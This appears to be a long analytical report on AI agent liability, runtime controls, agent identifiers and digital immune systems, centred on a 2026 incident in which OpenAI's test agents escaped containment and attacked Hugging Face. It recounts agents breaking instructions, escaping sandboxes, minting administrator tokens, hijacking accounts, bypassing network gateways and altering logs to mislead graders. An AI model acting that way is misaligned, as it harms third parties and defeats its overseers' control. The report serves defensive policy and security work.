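With agents, the hardest part is determining which precautions are reasonable. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision. A court therefore has to consider more than whether somebody was watching, and it might look at what the industry has promised to do. *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* (Schildkraut,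 2026) raises this possibility for the agreement that six technology companies signed in September. The agreement itself is unenforceable, but a victim's lawyer could ask why a company skipped the outside checks it had promised.

AI executives have also made it hard to claim that rogue agents are unforeseeable. According to *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026), they have said publicly that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions. A developer could argue that it wasn't careless, because no safeguard would have prevented the agent's action. The obvious reply is that a careful company would then have kept the agent away from other people's systems.

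A claim can also fail because of the type of injury. Courts in many US states don't let people recover purely financial losses in a negligence suit if they had no prior relationship with the defendant, and courts haven't settled whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

Even a victim who can prove carelessness has to decide whom to sue. The developer trained the model, another company may have built it into a product, the operator gave it access and a task, and a hosting company supplied the computing power. A host that doesn't know about an attack has probably not been careless, but that changes once somebody warns it.

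The operator is usually the easiest party to hold liable. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an operator can't claim that its agent acted independently. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it held the airline liable for incorrect information from its website chatbot. But developers are becoming more exposed to liability. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Britain has avoided much of the dispute over who is liable for self-driving cars by naming one responsible company in advance.

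OpenAI already faces two lawsuits, according to Dickinson Wright. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If Florida won, a judge rather than a legislature would restrict future development, through a lawsuit over past conduct. Hugging Face, which has the clearest losses, did not bring either case.

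### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions:

- Parts of the CFAA would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
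- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences.

The bill largely solves the problem of proving a developer's intent, because a prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone wanted or expected a particular break-in. Since the July attack, every developer of advanced models has had reason to know that agents can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. Negligence cases depend on a similar question, but here the defendant could go to prison. Experts on the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something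 unlawful, although some criminal statutes require only recklessness.

The rule for operators is less clear, because accounts differ on whose recklessness counts. MeriTalk describes the agent as what "recklessly causes" the damage, but a program has no state of mind for a court to examine. Hawley's own account, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is more workable because it makes users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, an operator would be liable for ignoring a known danger but not for merely overlooking one.

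Murphy says executives could face prison, and Hawley says the bill would increase criminal penalties. Neither MeriTalk article gives maximum sentences, fines or damages. Under the current CFAA, a first conviction for intentionally damaging a computer can bring up to ten years in prison.

On 18 November the bill was still a proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it lapses in January, the sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. He might accept a liability bill more readily than a licensing system, given what his officials say about lawsuits.

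Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would also impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This avoids disputes over whether a developer took enough precautions, but a developer may have to pay for an operator's mistake.

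### Contracts that pass the loss to customers

Congress is considering making developers liable. Meanwhile, at least one major AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright.

A clause like this binds only the companies that agreed to it. A stranger whose system the agent damages can still sue the developer, and a contract can't transfer a criminal conviction. But the clause can prevent a customer from recovering its losses from the provider. If the customer has also promised to reimburse the provider for outsiders' claims, it may have to pay the developer's share too.

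This is partly justified, because the customer chooses the agent's credentials and tasks. But the customer can't retrain the model, and the developer may be the only one who knows how often it misuses passwords in tests. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The bill also has a section on "unconscionable" limits to liability.

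### A worked case

Suppose a small marketing agency runs an agent overnight to tidy up old mailing lists and gives it the administrator login for the agency's file storage. A former client, a chain of dental clinics, once left an access key to its booking system in that storage. When the agent can't find some of the lists, it tries the key and deletes thousands of appointments it mistakes for duplicate contacts. The clinics lose $2 million. The developer's tests had shown the model using keys it came across, but the product lets it do so without asking.

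Under the existing CFAA, the clinics can easily show the $5,000 loss that a private claim requires, but they probably can't show that the agency or the developer intended the access.

In a negligence case, the clinics would argue that the agency gave the agent far more access than the job needed, and that the developer ignored its test results. Both would answer that the clinics should have cancelled the key when the contract ended. A jury might assign 60% of the fault to the agency, 25% to the developer and 15% to the clinics. If the court accepts the whole loss as recoverable, the agency would owe $1.2 million and the developer $500,000, and the clinics would bear the remaining $300,000. A clause requiring the agency to reimburse the developer could raise the agency's bill to $1.7 million.

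Under the strict liability Trahan proposes, the developer could owe the full $2 million, even if its tests had revealed nothing. Existing product liability law makes it harder for the clinics to recover damages. They would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product and that its design is defective, which often depends on whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the developer is the most exposed to liability, because it knew about the behaviour and added no safeguard. The agency would probably not be liable if it had forgotten that the key existed, since that is careless but hardly reckless. It would be more likely to be liable if the agent had misused a key the week before and the agency had changed nothing.

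| Rule | What decides the case | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| Existing CFAA | Whether a person or company intended the access | Nobody |
| Negligence | Who was careless, and whether the law recognises the loss | Agency $1.2 million, developer $500,000 |
| Strict liability for developers | Whether the agent caused the harm | Developer, $2 million |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable and the agency was reckless | Developer |

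The hosting company pays nothing under any of these rules, unless it ignored a warning.

### How liability affects autonomy levels

Liability changes an operator's choice of autonomy level only if the expected bill is larger than the savings. Suppose the agency saves $150 a night by letting the agent run unsupervised, and the chance of a $2 million accident is one in 10,000 per night. The expected harm is then $200 a night, so an agency that pays the whole cost will lower the agent's autonomy. If it pays only 60%, its expected cost is $120 a night, and it will leave the agent unsupervised. If it has only $500,000, its expected loss is at most $50 a night, however large the judgment.

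An operator that bears the cost of an accident can choose the cheapest effective precaution. Here, that would be removing the old key, which protects the clinics better than a reviewer who approves nearly everything. A statute that required approval for each action would have cost more and might not have prevented the accident. But liability can also encourage precautions that mainly help a company defend itself in court. For example, a company might add hundreds of approval prompts so that it can blame the employee who clicked "yes".

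Mandatory insurance is one way to cover damages that operators can't pay. The Washington panel discussed a proposal modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance against accidents. An insurer could act as a private regulator by charging more for an agent that runs at a high autonomy level with broad credentials. However, the insurer would need good data on past accidents to set its prices, and companies seldom disclose the full cause of an accident.

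Liability could make that shortage worse. Painter asked companies to publish more about unwanted agent behaviour, but Ohm showed how easily a candid report becomes evidence against the company that wrote it. Disclosure can also help a defendant, as when OpenAI cites its technical report in its defence, but a company's lawyers will usually advise it to say less. A liability law would work better with a duty to report incidents, because companies would then also face a penalty for staying silent.

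Of the four test cases, liability works best for a deployed agent that oversteps its permissions, because the operator is usually easy to find and wants to avoid the cost. It should also give developers a reason to prevent agents from escaping tests, though a near miss may cost them nothing. Frontier developers can pay for damage on the scale of July's, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, and a lawsuit compensates for harm only after it has happened.

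Hostile operators present the opposite problem from the July attack. Their intent is obvious and existing criminal law covers them, but they may be anonymous or live in a country that won't extradite them. Identifiers that link an agent to its owner would help only if the operator used them. Victims may instead sue the developer of the open-weight model, who can be found and can pay damages. Keith notes that liability is harder to establish once several parties have modified a model. A strict rule might therefore discourage developers from publishing weights, yet provide little compensation to the victims of models that are already public.

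People harmed by a self-sovereign agent may have nobody to sue. If the person who released it can be identified, a court could hold them responsible. It could also hold a host responsible for keeping the agent running after a warning. A judgment wouldn't stop the agent from running, but the agent's money might pay for some of the damage, provided the authorities can freeze its accounts.

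## Enforcing the limit while an agent runs

A law or the threat of a lawsuit gives an operator a reason to limit an agent, but neither restrains the agent. Instructions to the agent aren't reliable either. According to ITWeb, the research company IDC warns that any model "can find its way around controls embedded in its own context". Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly broke their instructions. An operator therefore has to build the limit into the systems around the agent, where it works regardless of what the agent decides.

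In May 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published joint advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). ASD tells organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and expand their use in stages. The agencies treat the security of agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Most of the measures below are much older than AI agents, but an agent works far faster than an employee and often looks for another way when something blocks it.

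Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to work overnight, finding overdue invoices, drafting reminders and adding notes to customer records. The company has chosen level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale, so the agent works alone but asks before any consequential action.

### Permissions and credentials

The operator first lists the actions the task involves and permits only those. The invoice agent needs to read invoices, write notes and save drafts, but not to delete records, move money or change anyone's access. The company sets these permissions in the database and the mail server, so a delete command fails even if the agent has concluded that it should delete something. The agent also gets its own account. If it used the manager's login, it would have all the manager's rights, and the logs wouldn't show which of them had acted.

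The agent's credentials should also expire soon after it needs them. The wholesaler might issue a token that works for one hour and only on the invoice database. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, would renew the token as long as the task is still authorised. Short lifetimes matter because agents leak credentials, and an expired key is useless to whoever finds it. ITWeb describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while trying to obtain another team's work.

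OpenAI's research environment in the summer of 2026 is an example of excess credentials. By design, many research workloads shared one credential for the internal package server. OpenAI found that agents had set up their first message board with this credential alone, without exploiting any flaw, and that they later used it as a starting point to gain administrator rights. With a separate credential for each agent, staff could have cut off one agent without disrupting the other workloads. OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, but three days later the rebuilt server was issuing anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

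Hugging Face's users had a similar problem. On 10 July, an agent found 14 of their tokens in a public dataset, all still valid and with permission to change content on the platform. Tokens that lasted an hour would probably have expired before any agent found them.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk in which OpenAI said that some of the accounts that programs use also had more permissions than they needed. Agents that got into one machine used these accounts to collect more credentials and eventually became administrators of a whole cluster.

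Expiry dates on credentials don't help if an agent can make its own. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing material the earlier agents left behind and used it to produce new administrator tokens. After a break-in, an operator therefore has to replace the keys that sign credentials as well as revoke the agent's access.

### Isolation from other systems

Isolation limits the damage when permissions fail. The invoice agent would run in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, which could connect only to the invoice database, the drafts folder and the service that runs the model. A firewall outside the virtual machine would block all other connections. Restricting an agent to approved destinations also prevents accidental leaks. OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, according to ITWeb.

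Isolation is hard to enforce because an agent can potentially reach anything its permitted services can reach. OpenAI's test agents got out through the package server because it could fetch files from outside. The operator should therefore follow each connection at least one step further and ask what would happen if the agent took over the service at the other end. The wholesaler's weak point may be the drafts folder. If the mail server automatically sends anything saved there with a certain label, the agent can send email without permission.

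Fixing the known routes is not enough either. OpenAI brought the rebuilt package server online early on 6 July with those routes blocked, and less than 47 hours later agents reached an outside website through a new route. On 19 July agents escaped from another container, partly because the machine it ran on still used software with a publicly known flaw. They then collected credentials and used them to create new connections between OpenAI's cloud systems and the internet, since nothing prevented a compromised workload from changing its own boundaries.

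OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and puts two independent layers of network controls around them, so that an agent has to defeat both. It also regularly uses its own models to attack the environment, because small configuration changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. These measures are sensible, but the account of them is OpenAI's own, and some of the repairs are unfinished. Smaller operators can test their own controls with little effort by trying to reach a forbidden website from inside the agent's environment after every change.

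Stronger isolation makes an agent less useful. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from that environment, and an agent that can't install software can't do some of the work OpenAI wants to test. The wholesaler loses little from stronger isolation because its agent needs only three connections.

### Approval for irreversible actions

Even with permissions and isolation in place, an agent must be able to take some actions that it shouldn't take alone. The Five Eyes agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions. In August, after an incident of unintended agent behaviour, ASD went further and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does. How practical this is depends on how many agents an operator runs.

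Suppose a company runs 500 agents, each of which takes 40 consequential actions an hour. If a person has to review every action, that makes 20,000 reviews an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can handle 120 an hour, so the company needs about 167 reviewers on duty at any time. To cover nights and weekends with 40-hour weeks, it would have to employ about 700 reviewers, more than one for each agent.

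If 2% of the actions are irreversible and only those need approval, requests fall to 400 an hour. Four reviewers can handle that many, and keeping four on duty around the clock takes about 17 employees.

| What needs approval | Requests an hour | Reviewers on duty | Actions an hour that no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequential action, 30 seconds each | 20,000 | 167 | 0 |
| Irreversible actions, 30 seconds each | 400 | 4 | 19,600 |
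| Irreversible actions, five minutes each | 400 | 34 | 19,600 |
| Irreversible actions plus those an automated checker flags, 30 seconds each | 596 | 5 | 19,404 |

This saves a lot of work, but nobody looks at the other 19,600 actions. Many of those can be reversed only if someone notices in time. An agent that gives customers the wrong discount can correct the records a week later, but by then the customers have paid the wrong amount.

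Reversible actions can also be dangerous. Reading a password changes nothing, so this rule does not require approval for it, but using the password later may do irreversible damage. Many early steps in the July attack were like this, as the agents looked through public datasets and checked which tokens worked.

Someone also has to write the rule that sorts actions into reversible and irreversible. If it wrongly classes one in twenty irreversible actions as reversible, 20 irreversible actions go through unseen every hour, or 480 a day.

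Four reviewers may not be enough even for the requests they do receive. Each would get 100 requests an hour, and in Anthropic's experiment people approved nearly everything after 50. Thirty seconds is hardly enough time to understand why an agent wants to delete a customer's records. If each review took five minutes, the company would need 34 reviewers, which is still about a fifth of the original number and would probably be much safer than having four.

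An automated checker can cover part of the gap. OpenAI uses a second model to review risky actions in its coding product, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records tested from the July attack. But a checker also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 19,600 remaining actions, reviewers would get 196 more requests an hour, which would leave five reviewers with almost no time to spare.

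Making more actions reversible is a better way to reduce the load. The company could hold deleted files for 30 days or delay outgoing payments until morning. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared "rollback" mechanisms that would let an operator undo an agent's actions on other companies' services too. Chan and colleagues point out that rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them. Rollbacks can't retrieve confidential data once it has left the company, so sending such data would still need approval.

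### Logs outside the agent's reach

The operator also needs a record of what the agent did, stored where the agent can't change it. A separate machine would log the invoice agent's actions, accepting new entries but not letting anyone edit old ones, and the agent's user account would have no access to that machine. The database and the mail server should also keep their own records, because an agent's report of its own work may be wrong.

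OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to mislead automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that graders or monitors ultimately saw, which is a strong argument for storing logs separately. The logs still may not have caught everything, since models can sometimes evade monitoring.

Jennifer Tang of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, argues in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that an agent's authorisation should respond to its behaviour as it runs, so that it loses access when it acts abnormally. After revoking access, the operator still needs good logs to find out what the agent has already read, changed or exposed. Tang also notes that detecting abnormal behaviour requires a baseline of normal behaviour. Large companies probably have one, but small and medium-sized companies often don't.

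The company with 500 agents would record 480,000 consequential actions a day, far more than anyone could read. Its logs would help investigators after an incident, but they provide a warning only if a program searches them for suspicious activity and alerts someone who can act.

### A way to stop the agent

In its July advice, ASD recommends that operators be able to interrupt or halt an agent. The simplest method is to end its process, but the agent may have started other agents or created accounts that remain afterwards. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to shut down six workloads and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disable 311 storage areas the agents used for messages. A stop function should therefore end the agent and everything it started, revoke their credentials and block their network access. The operator should test this function before the agent's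 first real task.

The function must also leave the work in a safe state. If the wholesaler stops its agent halfway through an update, some customers' records may say that a reminder went out when it didn't. The agent should finish or cancel each record's update before starting the next, so that stopping it leaves at most one record incomplete.

The most damaging delay in the Hugging Face incident came from human judgment. After the scanning alert of 27 June, OpenAI's responders found that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but they let the test continue. They saw no reason to stop it, so a stop button would have made no difference.

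OpenAI has since changed the default. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on systems that end a test automatically if nobody responds. It says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

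That claim benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this attack. The new rule is still an improvement, because uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in June the test was allowed to continue. But while staff spent 30 minutes deciding, the 500 agents above would take another 10,000 consequential actions. An operator could shorten this delay by having the alert automatically suspend the agents' credentials, then having staff decide whether to restore them. False alarms would then interrupt legitimate work, which would matter little for an agent that sends invoice reminders but a lot for one that runs a hospital's systems.

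The chip company Nvidia now sells an Open Agent Safety Platform that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their permitted boundaries, according to ITWeb. Keeping the safeguard separate from the agent is the right design, but there is little public evidence yet of how well the product works.

### What an agent identifier carries

All these measures protect the operator's own systems. When an agent contacts a bank or a website, the other side usually can't tell which agent it is or who is responsible for it. A login token identifies an account at one service, and many people may share an internet address.

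*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy that works for one user and has its own history. Each ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which could combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. The attributes are facts about the agent, or links to them. The paper suggests starting with a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance created or that created it. Those IDs would let an investigator trace a scam call by one agent back to the agent that organised hundreds of such calls.

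In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add two kinds of information. "Identity binding" connects the agent to a person or company, though perhaps only authorised parties, such as investigators, could see the name. "Certification" covers claims about the agent, including the autonomy level at which it may act. The ID could therefore include the autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose.

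The company that runs the agent for its user, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would normally issue the ID. People who run agents on their own machines would need another issuer. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

### How a bank would check one

Suppose the wholesaler later allows an agent to pay suppliers, and it asks the bank to transfer $40,000. The bank could check the agent's ID as follows:

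1. It receives the ID over an encrypted connection, so nobody can alter it on the way.
2. It checks the issuer's digital signature, which shows that the ID is genuine.
3. It confirms that the ID belongs to the agent making this request, since a thief could copy a genuine ID. The issuer can cryptographically tie the ID to the agent's messages. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) also describes a provider in the agent's home system that can confirm the agent exists.
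4. It reads the attributes. If the certificate requires human approval for payments of this size, the bank asks for evidence of that approval.
5. It stores the ID with the payment record and reports any problem to the issuer.

These checks don't establish whether the issuer is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their privacy policies. One study found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it. A bank would probably accept IDs only from issuers that somebody audits.

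A valid ID doesn't prove that an agent has permission to make a particular payment. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) lists what a service would need to know, including who authorised the agent, to do what, for how long and under what conditions. Some of the technical parts exist. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, supports authorisation, and engineers have sent the Internet Engineering Task Force proposals for standards on agent identity and delegation. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that these projects will produce protocols that work together but have no shared model of accountability.

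IDs would be most useful when an agent causes trouble in several places at once. Today, if an agent floods online forums with spam, each forum can block its account, but the agent can move to the next one. With an ID, all the forums could report the same agent to the ID's issuer, which could shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues also propose separate "agent channels", which a service could close during an incident without interrupting its human customers.

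### What an identifier would have added in July

Nine days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of OpenAI's package server, but Hugging Face couldn't tell from the name which agent had used the server or whom to contact. If the agents had carried a signed ID naming OpenAI, the test run and a contact, Hugging Face could have reported them on 11 July, and OpenAI could have looked up the run and ended it.

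This would have saved most of the nine days but might not have prevented much of the damage. The agents gained administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, so Hugging Face would have had to notice the attack, and OpenAI to respond, within that time.

The agents also probably would not have presented an ID. They used tokens belonging to Hugging Face's customers, so the first requests appeared to come from those customers. They also sent traffic through other companies' services, which would have had to pass the ID on. If an agent's own software attaches the ID, an agent that controls its machine can leave it out. OpenAI could attach IDs at its network gateway instead, but that works only if agents cannot send traffic around the gateway, and these agents got out by a route that bypassed the normal controls.

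An earlier episode shows how long stolen identities can hide an agent. From 13 May, OpenAI's agents used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered this about four months later. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May events, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further than OpenAI's report had described.

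A missing ID would be more suspicious if most legitimate agents had one. Services could then limit how much an unidentified program may do without blocking it, as Chan and colleagues suggest. But ordinary scripts without IDs also use these services, and tests for telling people from machines are unreliable. A bank can require an ID for large transfers more easily than Hugging Face can require one for every file upload.

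IDs also create risks for honest users. A record of everything an agent does can reveal a lot about the person it works for, and someone who steals an ID can get its owner blamed for an attack. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money or contact people, and say an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

In the first of the four test cases, a deployed agent that oversteps its permissions, the agent probably has a correct ID, because the operator has nothing to hide and the agent has little reason to remove it. An agent that escapes a developer's test may well have lost its ID. A hostile operator can run an open-weight model without an ID, use a stolen ID, or pay someone to lend theirs. A self-sovereign agent could get an ID from an automated issuer, but it would not identify a responsible person. In the last two cases, there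 is also no cooperative operator to set permissions, approve actions or press the stop button, so the bank's power to refuse the transfer may be the only one of these controls left.

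## The immune systems built against computer viruses

A digital immune system doesn't need a cooperative operator, because its detectors look for harmful programs and act on what they find. Computer scientists developed the idea in the early 1990s to fight computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. IBM built such a system, and the security company Symantec sold it. Some parts of the analogy with the body worked well in software and others failed, which matters for applying the idea to AI agents.

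### What the body's immune system does

Vertebrates have four defences that engineers wanted to copy. Their immune cells can tell the body's own proteins (self) from foreign ones (non-self). A fast general response attacks anything with features common to many germs. A slower response adapts to the particular germ over days or weeks, as the cells that bind to it best multiply and mutate until they bind very well. Some of these cells remain for decades, and this memory makes the response to a second infection with the same germ much quicker.

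New germs are unpredictable, so the body makes its detectors partly at random. T cells, a type of white blood cell, carry receptors that bind to particular proteins. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* explains that a partly random process builds these receptors, so some of them would bind to the body's own proteins. The thymus, an organ in the chest where T cells mature, destroys the cells with such receptors, a process biologists call negative selection. The surviving cells ignore the body's own proteins and respond to foreign ones, including those that no ancestor ever encountered.

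### Negative selection in a computer

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this process into a way of detecting changes to files. It has four steps:

1. Divide the data you want to protect into strings of equal length. These strings are "self", and they must be free of viruses at the start.
2. Generate random strings of the same length as candidate detectors.
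3. Compare every candidate with every self string, and discard the candidates that match one.
4. Keep comparing the remaining detectors with the protected data. None of them matched the original data, so a match means that something has changed.

Two long strings are almost never identical, so the method counts them as a match if they agree in at least a certain number of adjacent positions.

Suppose the protected data consists of the strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two strings match if they agree in two adjacent positions. The candidate 1000 fails because its last three digits agree with 0000, and 1100 fails because its last two do. The candidate 1101 doesn't match any of the four strings, so it becomes a detector. If a virus now changes 0011 to 0101, the last three digits agree with the detector and set off an alarm. If the virus changes 0011 to 0010 instead, the change goes undetected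 because 0010 differs from 1101 in every position, so a virus is only caught with some probability.

Let p be the chance that two random strings match, s the number of self strings, and q the chance of missing a random change that the user is willing to accept. A single detector misses the change with probability 1 − p, so D detectors all miss it with probability (1 − p)^D, which is close to e^(−pD) when p is small. Setting this equal to q gives the number of detectors needed:

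> D = −ln(q) / p

A candidate survives comparison with one self string with probability 1 − p, and with all of them with probability of about (1 − p)^s. The number of candidates to generate is therefore:

> C = D / (1 − p)^s = −ln(q) / [p(1 − p)^s]

In the small example, p is 1/2 and s is 4, so one candidate in 16 should survive. This happens to be exact, because only one of the 16 possible four-digit strings, 1101, passes.

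Forrest and colleagues mostly used strings of 32 binary digits and required eight adjacent positions to agree, which makes p about 0.05. To catch 90% of random changes, q must be 0.1. The first formula then gives 2.3 / 0.05, or 46 detectors. This number doesn't depend on the amount of data protected, but the number of candidates does.

| Self strings | Size of the data | Detectors | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
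| 8 | 32 bytes | 46 | 69 |
| 64 | 256 bytes | 46 | about 1,240 |
| 128 | 512 bytes | 46 | about 33,600 |
| 256 | 1 kilobyte | 46 | about 24.5 million |

Each additional self string raises the number of candidates by about 5%, so the number doubles with every 13 or 14 strings. This growth is exponential, and a kilobyte is a tiny amount of data. In the experiments, protecting 128 strings took an average of 34,915 candidates, close to the prediction.

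The growth is exponential only if the matching rule stays the same. Forrest and colleagues show that the number of candidates is lowest when p is about 1/s, so the rule has to become stricter as the data grows to keep that number at its lowest. For the kilobyte in the last row, a rule with p = 1/256 would need about 590 detectors but only about 1,600 candidates. But the user would have more detectors to check and need a new rule for each set of data.

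Real viruses were easier to catch than random changes, because they alter more of a file. The Timid virus adds 300 bytes to the end of a program, and ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials. When a single instruction was changed in another program, even 100 detectors missed the change 24% of the time.

Every computer can generate its own random detectors, which is the most useful feature for a shared defence. If five computers each have a 24% chance of missing a change, and their detectors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.24^5, or less than one in a thousand. An attacker who finds a way past one computer's detectors can't rely on the same method working on another computer. Ordinary anti-virus software gives every customer the same list, so a virus that evades it on one computer will evade it on all the others.

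The method also has serious limits. It doesn't detect deletions, and an attacker could in principle assemble a virus from fragments of self. Most importantly, it works only for data that rarely changes, because it would flag every legitimate change as an intrusion.

### IBM's digital immune system

By 1994, there were about 2,000 known viruses for the DOS operating system, and two or three new ones appeared each day. An expert needed hours or days to analyse each one, and customers typically received updates monthly. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, Kephart (1994) describes how he and his colleagues at IBM set out to automate the work.

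Kephart rejected self/non-self discrimination as a sufficient test. The body can attack whatever is unfamiliar because its chemistry hardly changes, and because rejecting a harmless substance usually does no damage. Computer users install new software all the time, so a computer has to presume that a new program is harmless. He argued that a false alarm could do more harm than the virus, since users might delete a program they need or stop using anti-virus software. At least one anti-virus company had already faced a lawsuit over a false alarm.

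He also saw that a computer can't simply destroy an infected program the way the body kills an infected cell, because the body has plenty of other cells but a user may have only one copy of the program. Most viruses leave the infected program working so that nobody investigates, which often makes it possible to restore the original.

IBM's design therefore treats a change as a reason to look further:

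1. A monitor notices an altered file or behaviour typical of viruses.
2. A scanner checks for known viruses and removes any it recognises.
3. If it finds none, the system runs, opens and copies a set of decoy programs, which exist only to become infected. When a decoy changes, a virus is almost certainly present, and the system has a sample of it.
4. The system compares the infected decoys and looks for instructions that are the same in all of them. From these it selects a signature, usually 16 or 24 bytes long, that is unlikely to occur in legitimate software. It estimates this from half a gigabyte of ordinary programs.
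5. It tests the signature and the repair method, then adds them to its database.

The monitor corresponds to the body's fast, general immune response, the signature to its slower, specific response, and the database to immune memory. IBM was already using most of these parts in its laboratory, where one expert working half-time could keep up with new viruses. Some competitors employed a dozen or more experts.

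The design also included a "kill signal", which IBM had not yet built. A computer that found a virus would send its signature to neighbouring computers. Infected neighbours would clean themselves and pass the signal on, while uninfected ones would store the signature without passing it on, so the signal would follow the path of the virus. Kephart warned that a false positive, a bug or a malicious user could set off a mistaken signal, and wanted fail-safes to stop it from spreading.

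The commercial version sent samples to a central laboratory instead. Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses* describes it, drawing on a 1999 paper by Steve White and others at IBM. When Norton AntiVirus found a suspicious file on an employee's computer, it sent a sample to the company's administrator, who could remove confidential information. The encrypted sample then went to a gateway, which checked whether the laboratory had already received the file. If not, the laboratory infected decoys, extracted a signature and tested it, and a human expert took over if anything failed. The cure returned by the same route, and the administrator could test it or let it install automatically on every computer in the company. The cure also went to other customers.

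IBM demonstrated the system publicly in October 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). The prototype needed less than two minutes to analyse most viruses that infect program files. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* (2000) compares the system with human experts in handling Melissa, a virus that spread by email in March 1999. Symantec's staff took six hours to produce a cure, and IBM's system could produce one in 40 minutes. This is a single case, and both companies had a product to sell, but a large improvement is easy to believe when a machine replaces hand analysis.

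Handling surges in submissions turned out to be harder than analysing the viruses. During an outbreak, the number of samples can increase a thousandfold, as thousands of customers submit the same virus and ask for a cure. David Chess, the IBM researcher who had suggested the system in 1991, told MIT Technology Review that making the gateways withstand sudden loads required unprecedented work. A shared network for reporting AI agents would face similar surges when its members needed it most.

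Symantec announced that it had licensed the technology in May 1999 and released the first commercial product in October 2000. Bussa admires the system but noted that it couldn't recover files that a virus had overwritten, that it might fail against a completely new type of virus, and that its single laboratory was an obvious target.

### When an infection dies out

A cure doesn't have to reach every computer in time. In 1991, Kephart and White borrowed a model from the study of human epidemics to work out how fast it has to be. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give the equation. Each of N computers connects to k others on average. An infected computer infects each neighbour at rate β, and its owner removes the virus at rate δ, after which the computer can catch it again. If I computers are infected, the number changes at this rate:

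> dI/dt = βkI(1 − I/N) − δI

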